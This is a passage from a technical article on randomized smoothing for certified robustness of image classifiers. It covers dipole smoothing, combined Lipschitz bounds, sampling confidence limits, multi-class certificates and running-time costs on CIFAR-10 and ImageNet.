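Levine and colleagues also tested dipole smoothing, a variant that needs less computation and evaluates the network at x + e and x − e. These points lie on opposite sides of x, so if both get the wrong class, moving x in one direction cannot bring it closer to both. The number of noisy copies needed does not explicitly depend on the image size. Dipole smoothing gave modest gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, mainly for images with small certified radii.

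Mohapatra and colleagues designed an estimator for which the number of noisy copies needed per image grows only with the square root of the number of input values. With 200,000 copies per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image, Euclidean certificates improved only marginally. The gains were larger for ℓ₁ perturbations and for changes to the red channel alone, because the gradient identifies which directions are safer. They also prove that the full set of derivatives at one point determines the smoothed score everywhere, so higher-order derivatives could in principle certify much more, although nobody can estimate them all from samples.

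### Adding the base network's Lipschitz constant

The steepest smoothed score comes from a base score that jumps from 0 to 1. If the base score has a Lipschitz constant L₀, it cannot jump and needs a ramp at least 1/L₀ wide. The slope of the smoothed score is then at most L₀ times the probability that a noisy copy lands on the ramp. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues prove that this gives

L ≤ L₀ · erf(1/(2√2·L₀σ)),

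where erf is the error function, which here equals that probability for a ramp centred on x. The bound is never larger than L₀ or 0.399/σ. The benefit is greatest when those two are equal. The combined constant is then 21% smaller than either, which makes the plain Lipschitz radius about 26% larger.

On a CIFAR-10 network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 5, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 27.2% with the network's own constant, 28.2% with the smoothing constant and 39.1% with the combined constant. All three figures use the plain Lipschitz certificate, so they are not evidence of an advantage over the inverse-normal certificate.

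Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to the inverse-normal scale in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*. This helps mostly when predictions are uncertain. With L₀ = 4 and σ = 0.12, their formula gives a Lipschitz constant about 15% below 1/σ when the vote is nearly even, and the difference disappears as the vote becomes one-sided.

The difficulty is again proving that L₀ is small enough. For a ResNet-110 trained with noise of 0.5, gradient ascent found a local constant of about 19, but the product of the layers' constants was about 10¹⁰, which is too large to improve the smoothing bound. For LiResNet, a network designed to have a small constant, the local estimate was 4.8 and the product was 6. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues used estimated local constants in their experiments. They present the resulting radii as an explanation of why smoothed networks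 resist attacks better than their certified radii indicate, not as guarantees.

### The price of smoothing

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, which can disagree with the base network. Noise also makes images harder to classify. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

Because the certifier estimates the vote shares by sampling, it has to use a lower confidence limit. This caps the radius even if every noisy copy gets the same label. At 99.9% confidence, the largest possible radius is 2.46σ with 1,000 copies, 3.20σ with 10,000 and 3.81σ with 100,000.

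With 100,000 unanimous votes, cutting the allowed chance of a false randomized smoothing certificate from one in a thousand to one in a million only reduces the radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Hu and colleagues consider a 0.1% chance too high for security-critical uses and argue that reducing it would take far more samples, but the number of samples here is unchanged. The chance never reaches zero, whereas a 1-Lipschitz certificate has no sampling error. The program that produces a 1-Lipschitz certificate must still compute a sound constant.

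Having many classes adds a further statistical problem. If the top class has 60% of the vote and the runner-up has 10%, comparing the two gives a certified radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5. Treating all the other classes as one class with 40% gives only 0.13. The larger radius requires confidence limits for many classes, and dividing the allowed error among 1,000 ImageNet classes makes each limit looser. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues group the unlikely classes together, which typically leaves three to five groups. They also point out that some earlier papers divided the error among too few comparisons, so their certificates were less reliable than stated.

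The largest practical difference between the deterministic certificate and smoothing is running time. In the test with the 5-Lipschitz network, the deterministic certificate took 0.004 seconds per image, and smoothing with 10,000 copies took 0.9 seconds. For the more accurate smoothed classifiers, Delattre, Araujo and colleagues report about 7 seconds per image, with 100,000 copies on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet.
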